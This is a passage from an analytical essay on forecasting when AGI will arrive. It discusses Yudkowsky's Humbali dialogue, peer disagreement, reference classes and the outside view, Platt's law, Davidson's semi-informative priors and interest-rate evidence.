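| Alternative that gets 20% | Its median | Combined median |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance, AGI sooner | 2025 | 2032 |
| Constant chance, same date as her model | 2035 | 2035 |
| Cotra's forecast | 2052 | 2038 |
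| Constant chance, 50,000-year median | about the year 52,000 | 2041 |

The same amount of doubt in every row moves the median three years earlier, six years later or not at all, depending on the alternative. In the first row it also lowers the entropy, because her own forecast already has the most entropy possible for its average wait of about 22 years, and mixing in the earlier model reduces that average to about 19. So Humbali's first and second steps both fail.

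A 20% doubt also can't move this median very far. The combined median would be 2030 if the alternative were that AGI arrives immediately, and 2041 if it were that AGI never arrives. The doubt affects the probability of distant dates much more. Her model alone gives a 2.5% chance that AGI arrives after 2100, and adding the 50,000-year alternative raises this to 22%.

Several commenters on the dialogue argued that a probability distribution already expresses uncertainty, so it should change only when new evidence arrives. That is right for a forecast that includes everything its author believes. But people often publish the output of a single model, as Cotra did with her best-guess inputs, and leave out the chance that the model is wrong. Humbali has a reasonable point if he is asking whether the forecast accounts for that chance.

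His mistake is thinking he knows where it should go. One commenter sorted the possible mistakes into misremembering the evidence, misjudging how strongly it supports each hypothesis, and failing to think of the right hypothesis at all. The last seemed by far the most common. A forecaster can't list the hypotheses she has missed, but she may be able to tell, for instance, that they will probably involve methods that need less compute than those she knows. That would be a reason to move her date earlier. Yudkowsky makes a similar correction in the opposite direction, shifting his own timelines slightly later because he has noticed from past errors that events take longer than he expects.

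### Which doubts deserve any weight?

Yudkowsky doesn't think every "what if" needs a share of the probability. In the 1988 scene, Moravec wonders whether slow changes inside neurons, which strengthen or weaken their connections, might add a lot to the brain's computation. Yudkowsky treats this as the sort of thing that could surprise a forecaster, but he dismisses the idea that the brain is already about as efficient as any thinking machine could be, down to every molecule of neurotransmitter. Humbali finds the two ideas equally plausible and asks how anyone can tell them apart. Yudkowsky answers that he learned how by seeing what had surprised him and others.

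Experts learn which errors are common in their field, and they can't always put this knowledge into words. A doctor may rightly dismiss a diagnosis that a patient can't rule out. But patients can check a doctor's record, while Yudkowsky's sense of which doubts matter can be tested only through predictions, and he declines to give a probability for any year. His argument shows that his confidence could be justified, but it gives an outsider little reason to think it is.

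### The case for moving towards other people

By the end of the dialogue, Humbali has stopped appealing to entropy and asks why Yudkowsky doesn't move towards what other people think. Philosophers who work on disagreement have made a much better case for doing so than Humbali does.

David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and a friend who is equally good at sums gets $45. You should become much less sure of $43, because one of you has made a mistake and you have no reason to think it was your friend rather than you. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement*, from the same year, turns this into a rule. Before thinking a question through, you estimate how likely you are to be right if you and an adviser disagree. If you then do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence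 that you are right. For an adviser you consider your equal, the estimate is 50%, so philosophers call this the equal-weight view.

Elga supports it by asking what would happen if you favoured your own answer every time. After many disagreements, you would conclude, without having checked any of the answers, that you had been right in most of them and were therefore the better judge.

Averaging forecasts has a mathematical justification too. For any set of forecasts,

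(error of the average)² = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

The political scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose one person forecasts 2030 and another 2050, and AGI arrives in 2035. Their squared errors are 25 and 225, which average 125. Each forecast is ten years from their average of 2040, so we subtract 100 and get 25, the squared error of the average. The average is therefore five years out, as good as the better forecast and much better than the worse one. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead, the average is ten years out and the first forecaster would have done better to ignore the second. But averaging never does worse than choosing one of the two at random, which helps someone who can't tell which to trust.

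The advantage of averaging depends on the forecasters making different mistakes. If two equally good forecasters have unrelated errors, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical error by 29%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the cut is only 5%. Equal weights are best only when the forecasters are equally accurate. If the other person's errors are unrelated to yours but typically twice as large, the best average gives their forecast a weight of one fifth.

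### What deference leaves out

Thomas Kelly objected in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that the equal-weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose two people have the same facts, which support a median of 2035. One correctly works that out, while the other makes a mistake and says 2055. The equal-weight view moves both to 2045, based only on their two opinions. Kelly thinks another person's opinion adds to the original evidence rather than replacing it, so the person who reasoned well should move less.

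Both of them believe they reasoned well, so Christensen asks people to judge each other's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Yudkowsky would then have to set aside his main reason for dismissing Open Philanthropy's date, which is that he thinks the calculation behind it is unsound. But Christensen doesn't ask anyone to defer to an absurd answer. If your friend says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill, you can safely conclude that your friend made the mistake. Yudkowsky uses the comparison with the brain's 20 watts to argue that Cotra's answer is absurd too, but for the reasons Karnofsky gave, it doesn't show that her report is as clearly wrong as a $450 share.

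Yudkowsky had already criticized routine deference, which he calls modest epistemology, in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that how far to trust an expert consensus depends on whether anyone gains by correcting it. Investors who notice that a share is too cheap can make money by buying it, which raises the price, so an amateur is unlikely to know better than the market. But nobody makes money by noticing that a central bank has the wrong policy. Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he felt vindicated when the economy improved after the bank changed course.

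In *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue published with the book, Humbali's cousin Pat Modesto insists that Yudkowsky had no right to expect his Harry Potter fan fiction to do so well, given how such stories usually fare. Yudkowsky replies that he had been thinking about how to write the story well, not about what someone of his standing was entitled to expect: "My mental world is about the book, not about me."

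This is good advice for people who know the subject well. AI timelines do resemble the central bank more than the share price, since nobody in 2020 could make quick money by correcting a forecast for 2050. But the book doesn't show that an outsider who distrusts the consensus will do better than it. Someone with no knowledge of AI gains nothing by thinking about the problem directly, and may reasonably rely on people who know more.

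### Who is a peer?

That person still has to decide whose opinion to move towards. Yudkowsky asks Humbali whether he should move towards the average person in the street, and so poll everybody on Earth. Humbali, horrified, says he means himself and the people he spends time with, whom he calls "credible". He says he has moved towards their opinions, but those were spread about evenly on either side of his own, so it made little difference. Yudkowsky adds that Open Philanthropy hasn't always existed and that somebody his age could think of many other groups to defer to. As with the 20% in the table, the result depends on which alternative one chooses.

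Under Elga's version of the equal-weight view, Yudkowsky and Cotra need not have treated each other as peers on the date of AGI. Elga discusses two people who disagree about abortion and about many related moral and factual questions. Each thinks the other is wrong on most of those questions, so neither would have expected the other to be right about abortion, and the view doesn't require them to split the difference. Yudkowsky and Cotra disagreed in a similar way about whether the methods of 2020 would keep improving with scale, whether past trends in algorithms are evidence about future ones, and what the brain's computation has to do with the date.

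But this exception would excuse cranks too, because they disagree with experts about nearly everything. A record of correct forecasts would be better evidence. Yudkowsky relies on having seen at sixteen that AGI would be important, years before most people who now argue with him, and tells Humbali that "your existence alone is not an argument unto me". That is good evidence that he can judge whether AGI matters, but weak evidence that he can predict when it will come, which he considers a much harder question. The dialogue also records that in 1999 he estimated that an AI able to improve itself beyond human level would arrive in 2020, and that a war would be fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He objects to people using his teenage errors against him, and one old forecast shouldn't count for much, but it is part of the only record he has on dates.

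Independence is just as hard to establish. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* describes Cotra's method as the biggest input to his view of timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. A reader who moves once towards Cotra and again towards Karnofsky therefore counts much of the same calculation twice. Counting the people at Open Philanthropy who took Cotra's report seriously would add even less independent evidence.

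Yudkowsky says that reading the report didn't change his estimate "in the slightest". Whether he was right depends on how much more likely such a report was to appear if AGI really was about thirty years away. Suppose he gave a 20% chance to AGI arriving around 2050, and thought a careful case for that date had a 90% chance of appearing if the date was right and an 80% chance if it was wrong. Seeing the report should then have raised his 20% to about 22%. It should have changed nothing only if he was certain that such a report was equally likely either way. That certainty is hard to defend, but a change too small to notice is quite reasonable.

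Kokotajlo settled on 90% instead of 99% for the five projects with a trillion times more computation. He treated other people's disagreement as evidence that he might be wrong, but he didn't adopt anyone else's figure.

### Karnofsky's partial answer

One commenter took the dialogue's main point to be that some methods only feel like solid ground that a forecaster is obliged to move towards, such as taking the outside view, maximising entropy or adopting the median of what credible people say. Shimi thought this left out the constructive half of Yudkowsky's argument, which is that forecasts should rest on an understanding of the subject deep enough to rule out most possibilities before any experiment does.

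Karnofsky said in his reply that he wasn't addressing this "meta-level core thing", though he might return to it. He came closest in the comments, after a reader suggested that the two men disagreed about how much evidence someone needs to ignore a forecast like Cotra's. Karnofsky answered that he didn't have an estimate from any other framework good enough to justify ignoring it, but that it wasn't "wild" to think someone else might. This answer gives up Humbali's position, because if a good enough model of one's own is a reason to ignore the report, then the report is one source of evidence among others, and nobody has to return to it merely because they are unsure. His answer doesn't explain how anyone can tell that their own model is good enough.

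### Who has the burden of proof?

Karnofsky says that he and Cotra both tend to adjust their forecasts towards later dates for generic "burden of proof" reasons, and that he does so more than she does. He thinks that if they had talked to Moravec in 1990, they would have given a later median than Moravec's for the same reason. His case against someone with very short timelines would mostly be that they have no strong positive argument and that the burden of proof is on them.

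Unlike Humbali's argument, this one relies on a claim about the world. Drastic changes are rare, so a forecaster who predicts one by a particular date needs good evidence. But Karnofsky mainly wants Cotra's report to move people who think transformative AI is nowhere close, and they have already allowed for how rare such changes are. If they then discount the report's answer because the claim is so drastic, they count the same reason twice. Karnofsky openly makes a small adjustment to his estimate for 2060, but he doesn't derive its size from anything.

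A reader of his reply pointed out that the burden of proof shifts when the question is what to do. People who think AGI is more than a generation away find it easy to put off preparing, and they would lose more if it came sooner than they would by preparing too early. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if AGI arrived within fifteen years. It is worth buying if the probability of that is above 10%, so a forecaster who cuts her estimate from 40% to 20% out of caution should still buy it. Karnofsky agreed, and he often acts as though 10 to 15 years remain, partly because he thinks his work would make the most difference in that case.

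When money and people are limited, preparing for an early date leaves less of both for other plans. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that AGI within ten years isn't extremely likely. He thinks the question matters because people working to prevent existential catastrophe put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes that soon, and too little into plans that take longer to work. If he is right about how they divide their effort, someone who assumes an early date to be safe could be neglecting the work that matters most if AGI comes later.

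## When does a reference class beat reasoning from the details?

Humbali tells anyone unsure of their own forecast to start from a base rate, and for many everyday forecasts that is good advice. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned this in the 1970s, while helping to write a high-school course on judgement and decision-making in Israel. He and Dan Lovallo tell the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the paper from which later writers took the terms "inside view" and "outside view". About a year in, everyone on the team estimated that they would finish in another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team, which he rated slightly below average, finished eight years later. The expert had already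 known about the other teams when he made his own first estimate, which was as optimistic as anyone's.

Experiments also show that past experience can predict better than detailed plans. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), people who first planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail made the forecasts worse. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. Asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before, so they could have forecast accurately by repeating that answer and ignoring their plans. Psychologists call this error the planning fallacy. It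 may happen partly because people imagine everything going to plan even when they try to be realistic, since their realistic estimates are indistinguishable from their best-case ones.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. In 2002 he and his colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. About nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 45% for rail and 20% for roads. A planner with these data takes the estimate for a new railway, looks at how far similar railways exceeded their estimates, and raises the budget until the remaining risk is acceptable. Guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British government in 2004 adds 57% to a rail estimate if the sponsor will accept a one-in-five chance of an overrun. Some overruns may come from promoters who deliberately quote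 a low price to win approval, rather than from optimism. The correction works either way, as long as future promoters behave like past ones.

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers tested forecasting methods in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of questions about world events, most of which had answers within a year. Randomly chosen volunteers received about an hour's training, which included advice to look for comparable past cases, and they scored about 10% better than untrained volunteers. The training covered other techniques too, so the result doesn't show how much that advice contributed. Tetlock advises forecasters to start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details, rather than ignore them.

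In all these tasks, forecasters could consult many earlier cases with much the same causes, and the outcomes came soon enough to check the forecasts and improve later ones. Nobody has built AGI, and an AGI forecast can take decades to check.

### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that past cases can help even here. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a thread on a mailing list about future technology, Hanson (2005) cited Kahneman and Lovallo's claim that the outside view is much more likely than the inside view to be realistic when people use both with equal skill. He wondered whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of looking at how long similar ones took.

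Three years later, he offered his own reference class in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), which divides human history into three eras of roughly steady growth.

| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Human population | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | Farming population and output | about 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | World output | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

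Each change of era took much less time than the economy had previously taken to double, and growth afterwards was 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson wrote that if another change followed the same pattern, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. His rounded figures give slower growth, since dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. He thought only machines able to do most human mental work could speed up growth this much, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries and no other innovation would affect enough of the economy. His forecast of faster growth is therefore also a forecast of something like AGI.

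Hanson estimated the date by counting doublings. The industrial era has already had more of them than either of the earlier eras, so the next transition looks overdue. But Hanson also considers a more speculative era, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and using that era for comparison moves his date to about 2075. (The six more doublings needed to reach 16, at 15 years each, would end nearer 2100.) So even a forecaster who accepts Hanson's method must decide whether brain growth belongs in the same class as economic growth, and that choice changes the date by most of a century.

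In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz doubted, about a later model of the same kind, that two transitions are enough to establish a series that follows a simple formula. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will continue either, and that any forecast of economic transitions needs some model. That is a reason to look at Hanson's numbers when there is nothing better, but two transitions are far fewer than 258 construction projects. Hanson himself put the chance that the pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half.

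### Who chooses the class?

Yudkowsky (2005) denied that anyone could take an outside view of when AI will arrive. He thought the method needs cases that are nearly "independent and identically distributed", like repeated throws of the same die. Kahneman's school course qualified because it was clear which other projects to compare it with.

Hanson also proposed a reference class for AI, made up of past predictions of events that the predictors had called unprecedented. A researcher could count how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find when he chose this class. Nobody keeps a list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the successes or failures that suited their thesis. Yudkowsky also asked why the class shouldn't be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end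 in N.

Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo set no such strict condition. They had warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones. He also said that simple statistical formulas often beat experts' intuitions, so a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. An article summary in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* also calls reference classes especially valuable for projects that are new to a company, such as entering a new market. But that company can look at others that have entered new markets, whereas AGI would be new to everybody.

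Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue in which Plato argues that the dead must come back to life because people who fall asleep wake up again. Whenever his opponent mentions a difference between death and sleep, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. The opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns down and doesn't relight. Neither has statistics that favour sleep over candles as the comparison, so each can only accuse the other of ignoring the outside view. If they argued about what happens inside a living body, they might at least find something to test. Yudkowsky considers this kind of dispute a sign that the outside view won't work on the problem.

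By 2010 people also disagreed about which reference class AI belonged in. A blogger called taw classed the idea of a coming intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world is about to arrive, which he claimed had never come true. Hanson compared the explosion to the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before will be far too conservative. He called this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say that it resembled their class and not the others.

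Yudkowsky's condition for a sound outside view is that the new case be as similar to the past cases as they are to each other. Hanson's eras may meet this condition, because the start of farming and the start of industry were so different that AGI might differ from both by no more than they differ from each other. But when past cases vary this much, a forecaster needs many of them to know what to expect. Hanson has two, or four counting the speculative ones, while Yudkowsky's essay-writing example has well over a hundred. The condition therefore has to cover the number of cases as well as their similarity.

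Hanson's main reply, in *Parsing The Parable* (2008), is that Yudkowsky's difficulty affects inside views too. Anyone who does statistics has to judge which cases to include. When people are very unsure, they disagree more about which cases to use, but also about which causes matter and how strongly, so Hanson saw no general rule that uncertainty favors inside views. He added that he had never called his analysis the only outside view or claimed that it trumps every inside view, and he thinks inside and outside views are typically of comparable value.

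Yudkowsky partly accepted this. Later in 2008 he wrote that neither precise calculation nor past cases will work for something new that also changes the underlying causes. He proposed using a "weak inside view" instead, in which the forecaster pictures the causes and draws only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favors one side. In objecting to Kurzweil, for example, he was confident that much faster minds would speed up progress in chips, but he wouldn't estimate by how much. A weak inside view would therefore not give a date for AGI either. One commenter doubted that this method does much better than chance, and Hanson wanted a record of what each style of reasoning had predicted on past questions. Yudkowsky had examples from engineering, but engineers understand their parts much more precisely than anyone understands AGI.

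### Similarity takes knowledge

Hanson is right that a forecaster can't avoid the problem by switching to the inside view. But Yudkowsky's examples show that choosing a reference class requires some knowledge of the subject itself. We compare a textbook with other textbooks, and not with Christmas shopping, because we know something about how people write books. Likewise, past computing prices are a good guide to future ones only if the same causes continue to operate, and the forecaster has to judge whether they will.

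Picking a reference class can take much less knowledge than forecasting from the details. In the 1890s, people had good reasons to worry about running out of coal. A commenter in one of these arguments pointed out that someone who ignored those reasons and looked only at growth in other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected the economy to keep growing at 2% or 3% a year. Yudkowsky suspected that the commenter had picked convenient examples, and mentioned nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet, which people who relied on past cases would have missed. The commenter answered that none of these had changed long-run growth. In these examples, past cases were a good guide to the growth rate but not to which inventions would appear. A date for AGI is a forecast about an invention, while Hanson's doubling times are a forecast about growth, including a jump in the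 growth rate itself.

### One name for many methods

People were using "outside view" for far more than counting cases by the time Kokotajlo wrote *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He listed what he had heard people call by that name:

- reference classes
- extrapolating a trend
- averaging several methods
- moving a forecast to correct for a suspected bias
- deferring to a large group, such as a market or the experts in a survey
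- distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction
- starting from a low probability, sometimes based only on intuition

Cotra's model was on both this list and his list of things people called the inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved reference classes, which is what Kahneman and Lovallo had meant by the term. After a comment from Yudkowsky, he added that people often call reasoning by analogy a reference class, although a real reference class needs more cases and closer similarity.

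The evidence about essays, railways and tournaments mostly supports using reference classes. But someone who says that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" sounds as if they have counted something, when they may mean only that it seems weird. Corrections for bias cause a similar confusion. A forecaster who thinks that people working on AI tend to expect AGI too early may move her own date later, but she decides how far by intuition and may forget biases that push the other way. The Japanese students, by contrast, could have calculated the size of their correction from their own records. Kokotajlo also criticised mixing outside-view and inside-view methods and choosing the weights by feel, which he said was neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the tournaments.

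He thought every method on the list was right for some situations, and asked only that people name the one they use. Naming the method would help with Humbali, who appeals first to a base rate and later to credible people, because evidence that one of these methods works is not evidence that the other does.

One reviewer of the post thought that Kokotajlo went too far. The reviewer had often made better judgements by remembering to take the outside view. People misuse the term, but they also misuse "truth", and the reviewer didn't think that was a reason to drop either. Tabooing a word is supposed to remind people why they wanted it, after which they can use it again. In the reviewer's experience, quoting the post's title in conversation had mostly made the conversation worse. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder position sensible but stood by his own, and suggested a poll to find out whether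 the taboo had helped or hurt.

Another reviewer agreed that the label made Hanson's growth argument sound stronger than it was, but kept using it. Methods on the outside list look for patterns in past events, while those on the inside list work from mechanisms. Knowing which kind of argument someone is making helps us judge whether it succeeds, without implying that either kind is better.

The second reviewer is right that base rates, trend lines and averages of expert opinion share a statistical core. They all use past observations as a guide to the next one without first explaining what produced them. Kokotajlo didn't dispute that the methods have something in common, but he denied that anyone had good evidence that it makes forecasts accurate, and he seems right. A statistical method is only as good as its data, and a trend measured every year for a century deserves much more trust than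 a resemblance to two events, one in prehistory and one in the eighteenth century. "Outside view" is a reasonable name for all these methods, but a reader can't judge from the name how much weight to give any of them.

The choice between these methods still affects forecasters' answers. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025), a forum post, discusses how people reacted to a graph from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The post mentions other outside views, including the failure of predictions since the 1960s that AGI was near, and the opinions of experts and superforecasters. Of these, only the experts and superforecasters gave any support to short timelines, and even they pointed to something like 2050 under some wordings of the question. The post suggests that this is why people keep using METR's graph instead.

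### Is AGI always thirty years away?

Yudkowsky uses an outside view of his own against Cotra. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, his character asks whether Open Philanthropy's report puts AGI about thirty years away, which its median does. Yudkowsky then cites Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always predict strong AI will arrive thirty years after they make the forecast. He suggests that Cotra's model had enough uncertain inputs to produce whatever number people find psychologically comfortable. If he is right, the calculation only justified a number that came from the forecasters themselves.

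The law makes two claims that one can test. If *Y* is the year in which someone makes a forecast and *F* is the year they name, then

*F* = *Y* + 30

So the forecast date should move back by one year every year, and the gap should be about thirty years.

Matthew Barnett drew the line for Platt's law through published forecasts of human-level AI that AI Impacts had collected. He thought the law held up about as well as one could expect of a half-joking claim. Karnofsky disagreed, expecting a proper trend line to lie some way from Platt's and to predict that a report written in 2020 would put AGI more than thirty years away. As Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*, Barnett then fitted a line by ordinary least squares and agreed that it didn't look good for the law. When he left out forecasts of dates after 2100, the line came much closer to Platt's, and the median forecast was 25 years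 ahead.

Least squares is very sensitive to outliers because it squares each error. One forecast that misses the line by 300 years counts as much as 900 that miss it by ten, so a few forecasts of AI in some distant century can tilt the line. That is a good reason not to rely on the first regression. But Barnett called his cut-off arbitrary, and it favors earlier forecasters. Someone writing in 1960 could forecast up to 140 years ahead and stay in the data, while someone writing in 2010 could forecast only 90. The cut-off also removes the forecasts that most clearly break the law. Taking the median forecast for each decade would limit the effect of outliers without excluding any forecasts.

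Alexander thought forecast dates for AGI had moved roughly a year later with each passing year since 1960, but he didn't think this was obviously true after 1980. Individual forecasters can also depart from this pattern. Moravec's forecast was ten years away in the mid-1970s and at least 35 years away a decade later. Karnofsky's median forecast was forty years away, and he knew several people who had read Cotra's report and put their medians fifteen years away or less.

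Karnofsky also questioned whether the law would discredit anyone if it were true. He thought it would be fairer to complain that AI forecasters have long answered "a few decades", and he thought this may have been a good answer all along. The table below shows how a forecaster who always said thirty years would have done for two possible dates of AGI.

| Year of forecast | Date forecast | Error if AGI arrives in 2035 | Error if AGI arrives in 2060 |
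|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1990 | 45 years too early | 70 years too early |
| 1988 | 2018 | 17 years too early | 42 years too early |
| 2005 | 2035 | none | 25 years too early |
| 2020 | 2050 | 15 years too late | 10 years too early |

Karnofsky thought Moravec's forecast was impressive even if AGI arrives around 2060, because he was comparing it with most people's feeling that human-level AI was nowhere close. By that standard, even an error of forty years may be forgivable. But someone who says in 1960 that AGI is thirty years away, and says the same in 2020, hasn't learned anything from the sixty years in between. They will be right only if they happen to say it thirty years before AGI arrives. The later forecasts in the table are more accurate because AGI has come nearer. So Karnofsky's reply supports "a few decades" as an answer to people who think AGI can be ignored, but it doesn't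 show that anyone who gave that answer knew how to date AGI.

### May Yudkowsky use this argument?

In 2005 Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's plan to collect predictions of unprecedented events, but in 2021 he relied on a collection of predictions about one such event. He can defend this because the law is about forecasters. There are no past AGIs to use for comparison, but dozens of people have said when they expect AGI, and they may well share some habit of thinking. The students' records were likewise evidence that their plans were unreliable, and a researcher could use them without knowing what the essays were about.

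By his own condition, Cotra's report belongs in the reference class only if a long calculation with published inputs comes from much the same process as somebody's guess in an interview. Checking this requires looking at the calculation. Her aggressive and conservative settings give medians fifty years apart, so she could have arrived at thirty years by choosing inputs that felt right, but the gap isn't evidence that she did.

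The law can justify some suspicion of Cotra's date. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that habit, rather than the calculation, determined it, and thinks habit would produce a median 25 to 35 years away 50% of the time, while a sound calculation would do so 20% of the time. After seeing her median of about thirty years, the reader should raise the 30% to 52%. If Barnett's first regression describes forecasters better than his second, habit is less likely to produce a median in that range, and the reader should raise the probability by less.

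Even a reader certain that habit had set the date would not know whether it was too early or too late. So Platt's law does not support Yudkowsky when he expects AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy does.

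## What do methods that use few facts about AI say, and how well have they done?

Some methods for predicting when AGI will arrive don't require an estimate of how much computation it needs. They use the number of years researchers have been trying to build AGI, long-term interest rates (which depend partly on how rich investors expect to become), or the predictions of panels of forecasters. None of these methods needs a theory of how AI works, so Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's calculation doesn't apply to them directly. But each still depends on facts about AI, usually at the step that determines the answer.

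### Counting the years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats the chance of success on each trial as fixed but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next trial succeeds.

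In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied this to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. People usually date AI research from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by the start of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the next sixteen.

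Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success and the first ten years a 91% chance. The ten-year figure also depends on how long each trial lasts. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

He therefore let the forecaster choose the chance that the first year would succeed. If that chance is *f*, and *n* years have failed, then

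chance of AGI next year = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

chance of AGI within *m* years = *m* / (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2. The table below uses *n* = 64.

| First-year chance *f* | Chance for the next year | Chance within 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1 in 114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1 in 164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1 in 364 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |
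| 1/3,000 | 1 in 3,064 | 0.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure to build AGI lower a starting estimate of 50% for the chance of success in the next year to 1.5%, but lower a starting estimate of 1/300 only to 1/364. So the failures so far are weak evidence that AGI is far away. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be assuming that it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

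Almost everything therefore depends on *f*, and Davidson looked to four reference classes for it.

| Reference class | What he took from it | Implied *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/3,000 at the lowest, 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Perhaps ten of them, few of which will arrive in any decade | below 1/100 |
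| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long they stayed unsolved | about 1/170 |

He has the best data for the conjectures, but he considers them the least informative class because proving a theorem probably isn't much like building AGI. The class he considers most relevant lists only successes, so he had to guess how much to allow for failed projects. He calls all four arguments fairly weak, settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, and picks 1/300 if he has to name one number. That choice is a judgement about how hard AGI is compared with other things people have tried to make, which requires some view of what AGI involves.

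Davidson uses more facts about AI when he changes what counts as a trial. The number of AI researchers has grown by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for research staff in general, so he also counts each 1% increase in the total years of research as a trial. This raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. He then tries counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. In one version, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the most expensive run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

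Davidson also uses some of the biological figures. He considers starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956, because a computer as powerful as a brain first became affordable around then. When he treats increases in computation as the trials, he sets the first-trial chance using the computation in a human childhood and in evolution. He admits that this departs somewhat from the spirit of his report, and he doesn't literally believe the biological hypotheses.

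His final estimate gives 30% of the weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible. This puts the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other plausible inputs give 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

If AGI might be impossible, Laplace's rule has another weakness, which is that its optimistic starting point can lead to a more pessimistic forecast than a lower one would. Suppose that in 1956 somebody gave 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. The rule made 64 years of failure very unlikely, so by 2020 this person should be about 94% sure that AGI is impossible and give it only about a 1% chance of arriving within sixteen years. If they had started from *f* = 1/100 instead, they should be 29% sure that it is impossible and give it about a 6% chance.

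The method also leaves out almost all progress in AI. With *f* = 1/300, the six years from 2020 to 2025 count as six more failures, which lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The result would be the same if AI had not improved at all in those years. Davidson lists the lack of evidence about how close AGI is among the framework's weaknesses, and he meant the result as a starting point to be adjusted using other evidence. It works well as a starting point, and it is a good answer to someone who thinks decades of disappointment make it silly to expect AGI soon. But anyone who still gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 in late 2026 is treating everything AI systems have done since 2020 as irrelevant.

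### Asking the bond market

Yudkowsky's test for trusting a consensus is whether anyone gains by correcting it. In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed to a market where people might gain a lot by correcting a wrong view of AGI. They argued that real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would have been far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon.

People save mainly to have more to spend later. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has less. In both cases there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more for it. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule,

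*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and *σ* how strongly they prefer steady spending to a mixture of lean and rich years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. An AI likely to kill everyone would raise *ρ* instead, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI turns out well.

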